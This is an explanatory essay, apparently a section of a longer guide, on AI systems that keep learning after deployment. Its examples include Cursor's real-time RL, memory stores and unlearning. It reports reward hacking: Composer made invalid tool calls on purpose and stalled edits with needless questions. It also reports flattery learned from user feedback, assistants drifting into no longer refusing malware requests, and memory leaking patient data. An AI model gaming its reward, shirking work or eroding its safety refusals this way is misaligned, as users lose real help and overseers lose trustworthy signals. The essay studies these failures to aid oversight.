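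According to Jain, who cites the company's own figures, the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and people did the same amount of coding, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and developers accepted 30, the new model would make 79 and developers would again accept about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, and the reward was designed to produce them. But the figures do not show that the model got better at writing code, or that developers kept the code they accepted.

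### Cursor Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company extended Tab's approach to it. The main reason was that a developer's computer can be simulated much more accurately than the developer.

Software in the editor turns users' interactions into signals, and data pipelines carry these to the training system. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from interactions with the current checkpoint. It then converts the responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor tests the new checkpoint and releases it if it finds no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. The signal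 is still noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. The company reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

All three are the company's own figures, and the post gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. Cursor has enough traffic that even changes this small could be statistically significant, but outsiders can't check. The post also doesn't define how long an edit must survive to count as staying, which could be an hour or a month, or specify whether these measures also feed into the reward. If they do, the test mostly shows that the update rule increased what it was designed to increase.

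Jackson and colleagues report two failures. One involved invalid tool calls, which are malformed requests to do something like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained them. A discarded example could never bring a negative reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks that it would probably fail.

The fault came from the filtering stage. If success earns +1 and failure −1, a proper attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. When the filter discards an example with a broken call, that example adds nothing to the gradient, which has the same effect as a reward of zero. A broken call is therefore better than an attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor Tab also earns zero when it shows nothing, but its designers meant to give the model a way to decline, whereas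 Composer's filter did so by accident.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. The post does not explain how anyone noticed the problem. The size of the penalty also matters. At −1, a broken call is never better than a proper attempt, but at −0.5 it would still be better on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

Researchers who train models on long tasks face a similar choice about attempts that exceed the maximum length. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixed results from discarding them. One study it cites found that discarding them made answers clearer and more accurate on short and medium tasks but helped little on the hardest ones. Another found that output length grew too quickly, perhaps because models could avoid a bad score by going over the limit. Cursor saw no benefit from discarding overlong attempts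 in small-scale tests and kept them in its training data.

In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward comes from the edits it makes, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The fault entered at the conversion stage, which penalized bad edits but not unnecessary questions. Cursor found the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the editing rate. A blanket penalty on questions would have been a poor solution, since Composer should ask when a request is ambiguous.

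Jackson and colleagues say that without a correction, editing falls steeply because the incentive to avoid it never reverses. They attribute this to a quirk in the reward function but don't describe it. Many update rules subtract the average reward before each update, which could cause this. Suppose five kinds of edit earn 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and a question always counts as much as the average edit, which starts at 3. The model replaces the edits worth 1 and 2 with questions. The average of the remaining edits is now 4, so the edit worth 3 has become worse than a question. This continues until the model makes only the edits worth 5.

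Developers can look for such loopholes before training starts. They list everything the system can do to avoid a score, such as asking a question, breaking a command, stopping early or exceeding a limit, and work out what each is worth under the update rule. Once the system is running, they count how often it does each on easy and hard tasks, and treat a rise confined to hard tasks as suspicious.

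### Do real users make cheating easier to catch?

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues consider it a bigger risk in real-time training, because the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects data, converts it or calculates the reward. But they argue that it's also harder to get away with, because real people trying to finish their work are less likely to accept cheating that would just earn a higher score in a simulation. They conclude that each attempted hack essentially exposes a flaw they can fix.

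Cursor's argument depends on the condition "If our reward truly captures what users want". Both failures occurred while real people were using Composer. Developers whose tasks ended in a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples and any evidence of annoyance in them. Cursor discovered the avoidance of edits by monitoring the editing rate, not through a fall in the reward. Complaints can serve as bug reports only if they reach someone by a route that doesn't depend on the reward. Users may also reward bad behaviour, as when their feedback helped make GPT-4o flattering in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

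Developers can catch cheating in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and recovered a deleted function signature from it. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring tools. The company's claim is partly right, because real users supply evidence that the designer of a simulation might never have thought to include, but someone still has to look for the cheating.

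### Late, missing and selective feedback

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which fits into a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will return only every few hours and will judge a finished result. Some of the most important outcomes take even longer to appear. If a bug appears after three days, Cursor may already have replaced the checkpoint fourteen times, and the company must either ignore the bug or learn from off-policy data.

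A late outcome also has to be matched to the action that caused it. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) proposes an algorithm that searches the log for the earlier event an outcome belongs to. If it finds no match, or has already counted the outcome, it keeps a record but does not learn from the outcome. This sensibly guards against attributing outcomes to the wrong action, but it could still bias the signal if failures are harder to match than successes. The specification should therefore include the share of unmatched outcomes.

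Even prompt feedback can be hard to attribute to a particular action. When Cursor trained Composer 2, it applied the final reward to everything the model wrote during an attempt. A single call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls barely affects that reward, and if the task succeeds, the update reinforces the mistake too. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more local correction. It inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. Whoever writes the hints also decides what the system adapts to, so the hints belong in the inputs field.

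Cursor Tab has a further problem, which is that it learns nothing about suggestions it doesn't show. Suppose the model shows a kind of suggestion with probability q, which it controls through one adjustable score (the log-odds of showing it). The slope of the average reward with respect to that score is

q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

Suppose a new version of a programming library makes a formerly useless suggestion worth showing, with a 60% chance of acceptance. If q is 0.5, the slope is 0.0875. If the model has learned to hide the suggestion and q is 0.001, the slope is 250 times smaller, and the model may take a very long time to start showing it again. A minimum rate of showing such suggestions would prevent this but would cause some interruptions.

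Users also choose when to comment. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) analyses 535,737 exchanges between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the team's own company. A language model labelled each user reply as positive, negative or neutral. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, so about 85% of the replies that expressed a verdict were negative. Yet the same labelling process classed only 8.6% of whole conversations as failures and most as partial successes. Percentages of replies and of conversations aren't directly comparable, but anyone who treated the expressed verdicts as a random sample would badly underrate the assistant. The team attributes the low share of positive replies to satisfied users moving on to their next request. The labelling instructions also favoured "neutral" in doubtful cases, which may have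 hidden some mild approval.

Giving negative examples less weight looks like an easy remedy, but the results are sensitive to the choice. The Qwen Team trained a model to imitate the logged responses and varied the weight on those that users had rejected. The score is an average over three benchmarks of software repair:

| Weight on rejected responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
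| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 | 37.2% |

The model could evidently learn from rejected responses too. A method that pushes the model away from them, instead of merely imitating them less, did better. It scored 59.8% on one benchmark, against 54.2% for plain imitation. These are also a developer's own figures, and they measure how well the model repairs software, not whether the verdicts represent all users.

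Selective feedback does the most damage when users comment on some kinds of answer more than others. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 cautious answers and 1,000 confident ones. Users praise 4% of correct answers of either kind. They reject half of the wrong cautious answers but only a quarter of the wrong confident ones, because confident mistakes are harder to spot.

| | Cautious | Confident |
|---|---|---|
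| Correct answers | 850 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 150 | 200 |
| Praise (+1 each) | 34 | 32 |
| Rejections (−1 each) | 75 | 50 |
| Total reward | −41 | −18 |

The update rule will favour confident answers even though they are wrong more often. The developers could reverse the ranking by reducing the weight on rejections from 1 to below 0.08, but that would mean almost ignoring rejections. A better correction is to divide each count by the rate at which users comment on that kind of answer. This gives the correct numbers of wrong answers: 75 / 0.5 = 150 cautious ones and 50 / 0.25 = 200 confident ones.

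The developers can estimate those rates only by checking a random sample that includes answers nobody commented on. The sample has to be fairly large, because with 200 answers of each kind, the standard error of the difference in error rates is 3.8 percentage points, too large to establish a five-point gap reliably. With 1,000 of each, it falls to 1.7 points.

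## Listing what can change and the rules that change it

Feedback affects later behaviour only if it changes some part of the system. When a user rejects an answer, one assistant might adjust its weights, another might save a note, and a third might lose the correction when the conversation ends. It is easiest to fill in the structures and update-rule fields together, from one list of the parts that can change and the rules that change them.

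To compile it, developers can start with everything the software reads to produce an answer. They then add everything the update process reads to produce an update, because some parts affect only later learning. For each part they find every person and program with permission to change it, and record the operation, the trigger, how often it happens, whom it affects and how to undo it. For an invented help-desk assistant at a university, the inventory might look like this:

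| Part | Changed by | Operation | Trigger and frequency | Affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context (the text the model reads before replying) | User, model, tools | Add text | Every turn | One user, until the session ends | Start a new session |
| External store (saved notes) | Model | Write up to three notes | Each closed ticket, about 200 a day | All users | Delete the note |
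| Prompts and instructions | Staff | Edit the file | Monthly review of complaints | All users | Restore the old file |
| Tools and surrounding code | Model | Save a script | A new script passes its tests, a few times a month | All users | Remove the script |
| Adapter (extra weights added to the main model) | Training program | Gradient steps | Every Sunday, on the week's tickets | One department | Load an earlier adapter |
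| Weights of the main model | Supplier | Replace the model | New release, every few months | All users | Return to the old release, if the supplier still offers it |
| Optimizer state (running averages of past gradients) | Training program | Update the averages | Every gradient step | One department, through later updates | Restore the copy saved with the adapter |

Staff edit the prompts in response to complaints, so the prompts change with experience even though no program updates them. The supplier's new releases may be unrelated to this university, but they belong in the table because they can explain a sudden change in the system's behaviour.

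Optimizer state is easy to miss because it has no effect on the current answers. The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes. Many optimizers keep a running average m of past gradients g and use it to move the weights w:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g, then w ← w − αm

Suppose a batch of corrupted tickets has brought m to 1. The staff reload an earlier adapter but forget to restore m. Even if the new tickets give a gradient of zero, the next steps have sizes 0.9α, 0.81α, 0.729α and so on. These add up to 9α, so the restored adapter moves the equivalent of nine full steps in the direction of the corrupted data.

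Undoing a change leaves its consequences in place. If the model wrote a script while following a bad note, deleting the note does not delete the script.

### Three levels of continual learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts continual learning into three levels according to what changes. In in-context learning, information builds up over the turns of one session and disappears when the session ends. In storage-based learning, the system writes to an external store that it can read in later sessions. In parameter-based learning, experience changes the system's parameters after deployment. A frozen system does none of these, and one system can combine several.

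They describe all of this with an internal state z, which holds whatever the system carries over from the past. After turn t of session s, the system draws its output y to an input x from the distribution

p(y | z_{s,t}, x)

In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers, whoever asks it and whenever.

"Parameters" here includes how the models in a system are connected, so an agent that changes those connections is a parameter-based learner even if all its weights stay fixed. The levels also overlap. Looking up documents is storage-based, but Pacchiardi and colleagues classify updates to the lookup index as parameter-based.

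A change's level doesn't determine how many people it affects. The help desk's notes are storage-based and affect everyone, while its adapter is parameter-based and affects one department. A bad note could do more harm than a bad weight update, so the inventory records whom each change affects.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blog post *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses "continual learning" more narrowly, to mean only changes to the weights. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it looks the name up, and the model itself does not change. The post makes this distinction mainly because developers can delete a harmful document but, as with the spam filter, cannot reliably remove its effect on the weights.

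This is correct for removing a single pattern. Developers can still restore an old checkpoint, but they lose everything the model has learned since. If Cursor found a problem in Composer after three weeks of five-hour cycles, it would have to give up about 100 later checkpoints.

The choice of definition also affects how long a safety test stays valid. Under the narrow definition, a test of a chatbot with frozen weights stays valid until the next release. But six months of shared notes can make the same weights produce different answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that even within one long conversation, current models can become less capable and easier to talk out of their safety rules. The broader definition is therefore better for the structures field. The narrow one does reflect a real difference in repair, which the inventory records in its last column.

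The Oxford post also contrasts continual learning with discrete retraining, in which developers train, test and release one version at a time. Its hypothetical example, a coding assistant whose weights change as users accept and reject suggestions, closely resembles Cursor Tab, although Cursor releases its updates as separate checkpoints. Recording the length of the update cycle and the tests each checkpoint has to pass matters more than deciding whether a two-hour cycle counts as discrete or continual.

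### Control data

Software engineers have also argued about which changes count as adaptation. By a common definition, a program is self-adaptive if it changes its behaviour when its circumstances change. Bruni, Corradini and colleagues (2012), in *A Conceptual Framework for Adaptation*, object that this covers almost any program with an "if" statement. They ask the designer to choose some of the data that govern the program's behaviour as control data, and define adaptation as changing them while the program runs. A component is adaptable if its control data can be changed during a run, adaptive if they are changed in at least some runs, and self-adaptive if the component changes them itself.

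One example is a robot that asks for help if an object is too heavy and otherwise pushes it. A sensor reading sets the variable "tooHeavy". If the designer treats this variable as ordinary data, asking for help is part of the robot's normal work. If the designer treats it as control data, the same action follows an adaptation.

In their formal model, a system combines a fixed part FC with control data CD. Suppose its environment changes from E to E′, and the system no longer achieves its goal ψ. An adaptation replaces CD with CD′ so that it does:

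FC ∥ CD ∥ E′ ⊭ ψ, but FC ∥ CD′ ∥ E′ ⊨ ψ

The symbol ∥ means the parts run together, and ⊨ means the result achieves the goal. If the university replaces its login system, for example, the help desk's old notes give wrong instructions. New notes correct the answers while everything else stays the same.

When a provider designates a system's control data, others can check its claim about what changes. Suppose the provider declares that only the notes change. An auditor can save copies of the whole system on two dates and compare them file by file. If the prompt file has changed, the declaration is false. The auditor can also restore the old notes and see whether the old answers return.

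Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of control data is arbitrary. A designer could designate no data, so that the system never adapts, or all of it, so that every change is an adaptation. Their own choice changed between two papers that discuss a standard IBM design, in which a control loop monitors and modifies a component. The 2012 paper counted whatever the loop sensed or modified as control data, while *A White Box Perspective on Behavioural Adaptation* (2015) counted only what the loop modified. The 2015 version suits a specification better because sensed data belong in the inputs field.

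The 2015 paper argues that designating control data makes the designer, rather than the observer, responsible for saying what counts as adaptation. This is useful if the designer is candid, but a provider could designate only the weights and then truthfully claim, by this definition, that a chatbot with a million saved notes never adapts. A specification should prevent this by designating every part that experience can change and that can affect later answers or updates. Even then, adaptation can be hard to separate from ordinary work in a program where the two are entangled.

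### What each update rule can learn

The same correction can have very different effects depending on which update rule handles it.

| Update rule | What it can learn | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step on all weights | Skills and habits that nobody has put into words | A change reliably confined to one case |
| Low-rank adapter | Similar things, through a restricted change to the weights | Anything that needs a less restricted change |
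| Note written to a store | A fact or procedure from a single experience | A skill the model can't perform from written instructions |
| Prompt rewritten by the model | A standing rule for every task | More than fits in the prompt |
| Scheduled retraining | Whatever training can extract from the collected data | Anything that happened after the data were collected |

Composer learns by gradient steps on all its weights. The same weights contribute to many behaviours, so side effects are hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that became more inclined to talk about goblins because developers had rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality. Safety training has no special protection, because its effects are stored in the same weights.

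A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so the adapter has only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. It is small enough to keep one for each department, and removing it restores the original model exactly. A small adapter can still have a large effect because its output is added every time the model uses W. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues' report on an October 2025 seminar, includes a talk by Andrew Bagdanov on the field's move towards adapters and similar methods. Bagdanov said that a systematic comparison of their efficiency and accuracy was still missing.

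Notes can work after a single experience, but their content depends on the instructions for writing them. In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), a model reviews each attempt at a task and writes at most three notes. Each note has a title, a description of when to use it and one to three sentences of advice. The instructions forbid task-specific names and literal values. If an agent discovers that a test database uses port 5433 instead of the usual 5432, it can't save the number, but it could save the advice to check the configuration file. The restriction makes the notes more general, but the agent has to look up the port again every time.

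The model also has to identify why a successful attempt succeeded. If the attempt succeeded by luck, the resulting note may contain irrelevant advice. A note has no effect unless the system retrieves it at the right moment.

A prompt doesn't need retrieving, because the model reads it before every task. But each rewrite can lose existing instructions. If a prompt contains 40 instructions and each has a 99% chance of surviving a nightly rewrite, about 15 of the originals remain on average after 100 nights (40 × 0.99¹⁰⁰). Adding new instructions without rewriting the old ones avoids this but eventually fills the prompt.

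With scheduled retraining, developers can train the model from scratch on both old and new data and leave out anything they no longer want it to learn. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars. The system also learns nothing between runs unless it has another update rule.

Combining update rules can let a system adapt quickly without constant training. Participants in the October 2025 seminar thought it promising to have models learn in context and then periodically train what they learned into their weights. A specification has to list this transfer as a separate update rule, because knowledge that anyone could delete from a note can't be reliably removed once it is in the weights.

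### When an update rule stops teaching

A training program can keep changing a network's weights while the network learns less and less from new data. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at what it learned earlier.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated loss of plasticity in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using a long series of image-recognition tasks. Each task was to distinguish two randomly chosen classes of picture, such as cats and houses. The network trained for 250 passes on 1,200 images, was tested on 200 others and then moved on to the next pair. Later pairs were no harder on average, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well.

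By the 2,000th task, networks that had reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks performed near or below the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. These results are averages over 30 runs. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier preprint of this research, reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

The 2024 paper also trained an image classifier on five classes and added five more at a time, keeping all the old data. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it lowered accuracy. With all 100 classes, the classifier was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images. In a third experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk on a floor whose friction never changed. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improved for about three million steps and then its performance collapsed, so loss of plasticity does not require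 a changing environment.

In these experiments many of the network's units became dormant, meaning that they were almost never active. Dohare and colleagues therefore added a second operation to the update rule, which occasionally replaces the least useful unit. They measure usefulness u by how active a unit is and how strongly it connects to the next layer:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing weights. The new unit has random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so at first it does not affect the network's output. In the last layer of the image classifier, which had 512 units, a unit was replaced about once every 200 updates. The method prevented the loss in the image tasks and, together with a small penalty on large weights, largely prevented it in the walking task. Anyone who uses it should list the replacements under the update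 rule, since they change weights without following a gradient.

Lyle and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, found that networks lose plasticity through several independent mechanisms and that no single fix works in every case. In their tests, combining layer normalization, which rescales the signals within a layer, with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, was highly effective. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning*, distinguish between networks that can no longer learn and networks that still train well but do worse on test data. A developer who watches only the training loss will miss the second problem.

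In the original image test, Dohare and colleagues also helped the network by resetting its final layer at the start of each task. They acknowledge that this reveals when the task changes, and they did not do it in their other experiments. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) removes the reset from the image test, which makes the test more like deployment, where the system isn't told when its environment changes.

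Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding tables that represent tokens. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell and discarded the copy. All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The number of language tasks T before this began grew with the number of parameters P:

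T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

Doubling the size of a model delays the onset of plasticity loss by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts onset after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. The three smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages.

These experiments are good evidence that the problem exists in language models, but the effect was small. Differences between the languages often obscured it, and the researchers had to smooth the curves to find the onset. The prediction for a billion parameters also goes well beyond the largest model they tested. If it holds, the tokens used before release count too, so a model may have already lost some of its capacity to learn by the time it is deployed.

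Restarting from random weights is not an easy solution to lost plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) tested this during continued training of language models and found that the reset model did no better than one that had already lost plasticity, because the reset had erased too much useful knowledge.

Developers can use a version of the Vietnamese test on their own systems. Every three months, the help desk could train copies of its first adapter and its current one on the same 500 tickets about unfamiliar software, then test both on 200 more. If the first adapter reaches 80% and the current one only 70%, the update rule works less well than it did at first. Both copies should start with a fresh optimizer state, as the language models did at the start of each task, so that old running averages can't explain the difference.

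### The part nobody listed

Developers usually remember the parts they designed to learn, but can overlook a component that learns for some other purpose. Suppose the help-desk assistant searches the university's support pages and reads the top three results before answering. The search engine ranks pages higher when people click on them. It predates the assistant by years, and nobody included its ranking in the inventory.

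Most people who search for "can't log in" have forgotten their password, so they click on the page about resetting passwords, and it rises to the top of the results. The assistant then starts recommending a reset to people whose accounts have expired. It is adapting to clicks on the search page, including clicks by people who have never used the assistant, even though its weights, notes and prompts have not changed.

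The staff can detect the error by holding every listed part constant and repeating old questions. Suppose they ask 500 saved questions in March and again in June, with the same model, adapter, notes, prompts, tools and code, and a new session for each question. In March, 60 answers (12%) recommend a password reset, and in June 110 do (22%). The standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be random variation, and something missing from the inventory has probably changed.

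To find it, they can give the June system the search results saved in March. If the share of reset recommendations falls back to about 12%, the ranking is the missing part. The ranking's entry in the inventory would read "changed by clicks, continuously, for all users", and the clicks would go in the inputs field.

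## Stating what the system remembers

The search ranking that the help desk overlooked was a form of memory because it stored the effect of past clicks. Holland's question about memory covers only what the present structure doesn't already summarize. If two copies of the spam filter have identical weights, but one has had its store of rescued messages emptied, both will sort today's mail the same way, but their weights will differ after tonight's update. The store is memory in Holland's sense because the current weights alone don't determine the updated ones.

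Other memory acts sooner. A note in the help-desk assistant's store can change the very next answer without any update to the weights. The field has to cover both kinds, with seven entries for each store. For the help desk, they might read:

| Entry | Ticket log | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| What the system writes | Every ticket and reply | Up to three pieces of advice per closed ticket |
| Form | Original text | The model's summary |
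| Who decides | The software saves everything | The model |
| How long it stays | 90 days | Until someone deletes it |
| Who can read it | Three staff members and the training program | The assistant, whoever is asking |
| What triggers recall | Adapter training on Sunday | A new ticket on a similar subject |
| How to delete it | By ticket number | One note at a time |

The last row is a problem when a student asks the staff to delete a ticket. The staff can find the ticket by its number, but they can find the notes made from it only if the software saved that number with each note. At up to 600 notes a day, the store could reach 219,000 notes in a year, too many to search by reading.

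The entry for a store's readers should list the people whose questions can bring up a record, as well as the programs that read the store. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at a medical practice that keeps notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves the first patient's records and copies them into its reply. This happens even though nobody attacked the system and no single memory operation failed.

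A memory store needs a retention rule even if nobody plans to delete anything from it, because it can fill up. The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives an example with invented numbers. A model can read a million tokens at once and needs half of that space for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes on each, the other half is full after 50 days. The specification should state what to remove at that point. The post predicts that a newer model will take over and compress its predecessor's notes, so a note may still be in use after the model that wrote it has been replaced.

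### What people can inspect and remove

Vector stores, logs, notes and weights differ in how easily people can check and clear them. A vector store is a searchable collection of text passages. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the current question.

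| Form | What people can inspect | How to remove one record | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log or replay buffer (examples saved for later training) | The original events | Delete the entry | Notes and weights that already reflect it |
| Written notes | Readable statements, often without their source | Delete or edit the note | Other notes and scripts based on it |
| Vector store | The passages, but not the meaning of the numbers | Delete the passage and its embedding | Other passages with the same fact |
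| Weights | Mostly behaviour, through tests | Retrain without the record | A trace that tests may miss |

Notes are the easiest of these to read, but they can be wrong. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing moves an agent's memory away from the facts. For example, a student might write in a ticket that she would rather get emails than calls during exams. The first summary might be "prefers email", and after a few more rewrites the note might become "never phone her". The paper proposes measuring this drift by the distance between the embedding of the current memory and that of a trusted reference record. This could serve as an alarm, but an embedding may hardly change when a summary loses the word "not". It is safer to keep the original ticket for as long as the note, although this means holding more personal data.

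Summaries can also create claims that no source contained. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, two authorized emails mention severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees. The memory merges them into a range for European staff, and when a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000. Deleting one of the emails would leave the range in memory.

Several widely used assistants already keep notes. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Claude and ChatGPT both write and store short memories. Its author also maintains a file for Claude that every new agent receives at the start, with pointers to longer documentation that the agents can search. OpenClaw, an agent that works inside the user's computer, reads and writes its memory as plain text files. From this, a user can fill in what form the memory takes and, for the files, how to read and delete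 it. The user still doesn't know what makes the agent write a note, how long the note stays, or whether deleting it also clears backups and later notes based on it. The recall entry matters too, because models use the same note differently. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 brings up irrelevant notes that Claude ignores.

### How new learning overwrites old

A model with two weights is enough to show how learning a new task can make a network forget an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the model calculates how strongly to recommend a password reset:

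score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if a ticket mentions logging in, and x₂ is 1 if it mentions an old account. Tickets in task A mention both, and their correct score is 1. Tickets in task B mention only logging in, and their correct score is 0. The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 solve both tasks.

The training program starts with both weights at zero and trains on task A alone. Both inputs are 1, so gradient descent raises the weights equally and stops when each is 0.5. The program then trains on task B alone, where the score is 0.5 and should be 0. Because x₂ is zero, only w₁ can change, and w₁ falls to 0. The model now handles B correctly, but its score on A has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Task B's data contained no evidence that w₁ contributed half of the score on A.

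Replay reduces forgetting by mixing stored examples of the old task into the new training. If the program returns to A, it raises both weights by 0.25. Another round of B brings w₁ back to 0 and leaves a score of 0.75 on A. Each further round halves the remaining error, so the weights approach 0 and 1. Replay requires storage and extra training, and developers have to keep users' records for as long as they want to keep rehearsing the skill.

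Regularization needs no stored examples. It adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their old values:

loss = w₁² + λ[(w₁ − 0.5)² + (w₂ − 0.5)²]

The first term is the squared error on B, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at w₁ = 0.25 and w₂ = 0.5. The model then forgets less of A, scoring 0.75 on it instead of 0.5, but it also learns less of B, scoring 0.25 instead of 0.

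A better penalty would apply only to changes in w₁ + w₂, since A depends only on that sum, and it would lead to the perfect solution. But it requires knowing how the weights interact. A network with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so a practical method may have to use only one importance value per weight.

The old task could be refusing to write malware. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction might stop refusing. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant learns over thousands of conversations to give in. A replay buffer should therefore include requests the assistant must still refuse, as well as examples of the skills users notice.

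### Deleting what the weights have learned

Forgetting a task does not delete its effect on the weights. After training on A and then B without replay, the two-weight model ended at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.5. A model trained only on B would have kept both weights at zero, because its first score was already correct. The 0.5 therefore comes from training on A, even though the model now gets A wrong. Deleting the task A tickets from the log would not change that weight.

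Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained model. The strictest standard requires the resulting model to be equivalent to one that never trained on those data. One approach that takes little compute is to train the model away from its old answer. Suppose the developers push the score on A down from 0.5 to 0, which is what a model that never saw A would give. Both weights fall by 0.25, to −0.25 and 0.25. The model now passes a test on A alone. But the score on B has become −0.25, so the deletion has damaged a skill that the developers wanted to keep. A ticket that mentions only an old account gets 0.25, where the model that never saw A would give 0, so some of the effect of A remains.

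In a real network, every later update also starts from weights that the deleted record had already changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative believes developers cannot reliably remove such effects, though it offered no experiments, so this is an informed judgement. Still, a provider who claims to have removed someone's data from a model's weights should have to show more than that the model no longer repeats the data.

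Retraining is reliable but depends on old data. Suppose a student's ticket entered the help desk's adapter in week 30 and she asks for its removal in week 52. The staff would have to reload the adapter from week 29 and repeat 23 updates without her ticket. This requires 161 days of other people's tickets, but the log keeps only 90. They can either leave the ticket's trace in the adapter or give up 23 weeks of learning. A short retention period protects privacy in the log, but it can rule out removing data from the weights later.

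Delaying training avoids part of this problem. If tickets wait thirty days before they reach the adapter, staff can meet any request made in that time by deleting the ticket and its notes. The adapter will always be a month behind, which is acceptable for a help desk but would not suit Cursor, whose method needs fresh data.

### Memory that changes behaviour on its own

Notes are easier to delete than changes to a model's weights, but they can change behaviour just as much. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software-repair tasks and summarize the strategies it had used. They then tested the agent on requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. The weights of the underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change.

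| | No memory | With its strategies | With its strategies and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The warning to use memories for reference only and decide independently restored a little over a quarter of the lost refusals. The drop in refusals is large, but the test covered one agent and one model. It also compared the strategies against a baseline with no memory, so some of the effect might come from any long text about coding.

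In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and the feedback on them, and then a new request. In a medical case, the agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave no unsafe answers without the histories. With the histories, they answered unsafely 71.8% of the time on average, and a warning like the one above reduced this to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, these figures show how strongly a bad history can steer a good model but not how often such histories arise.

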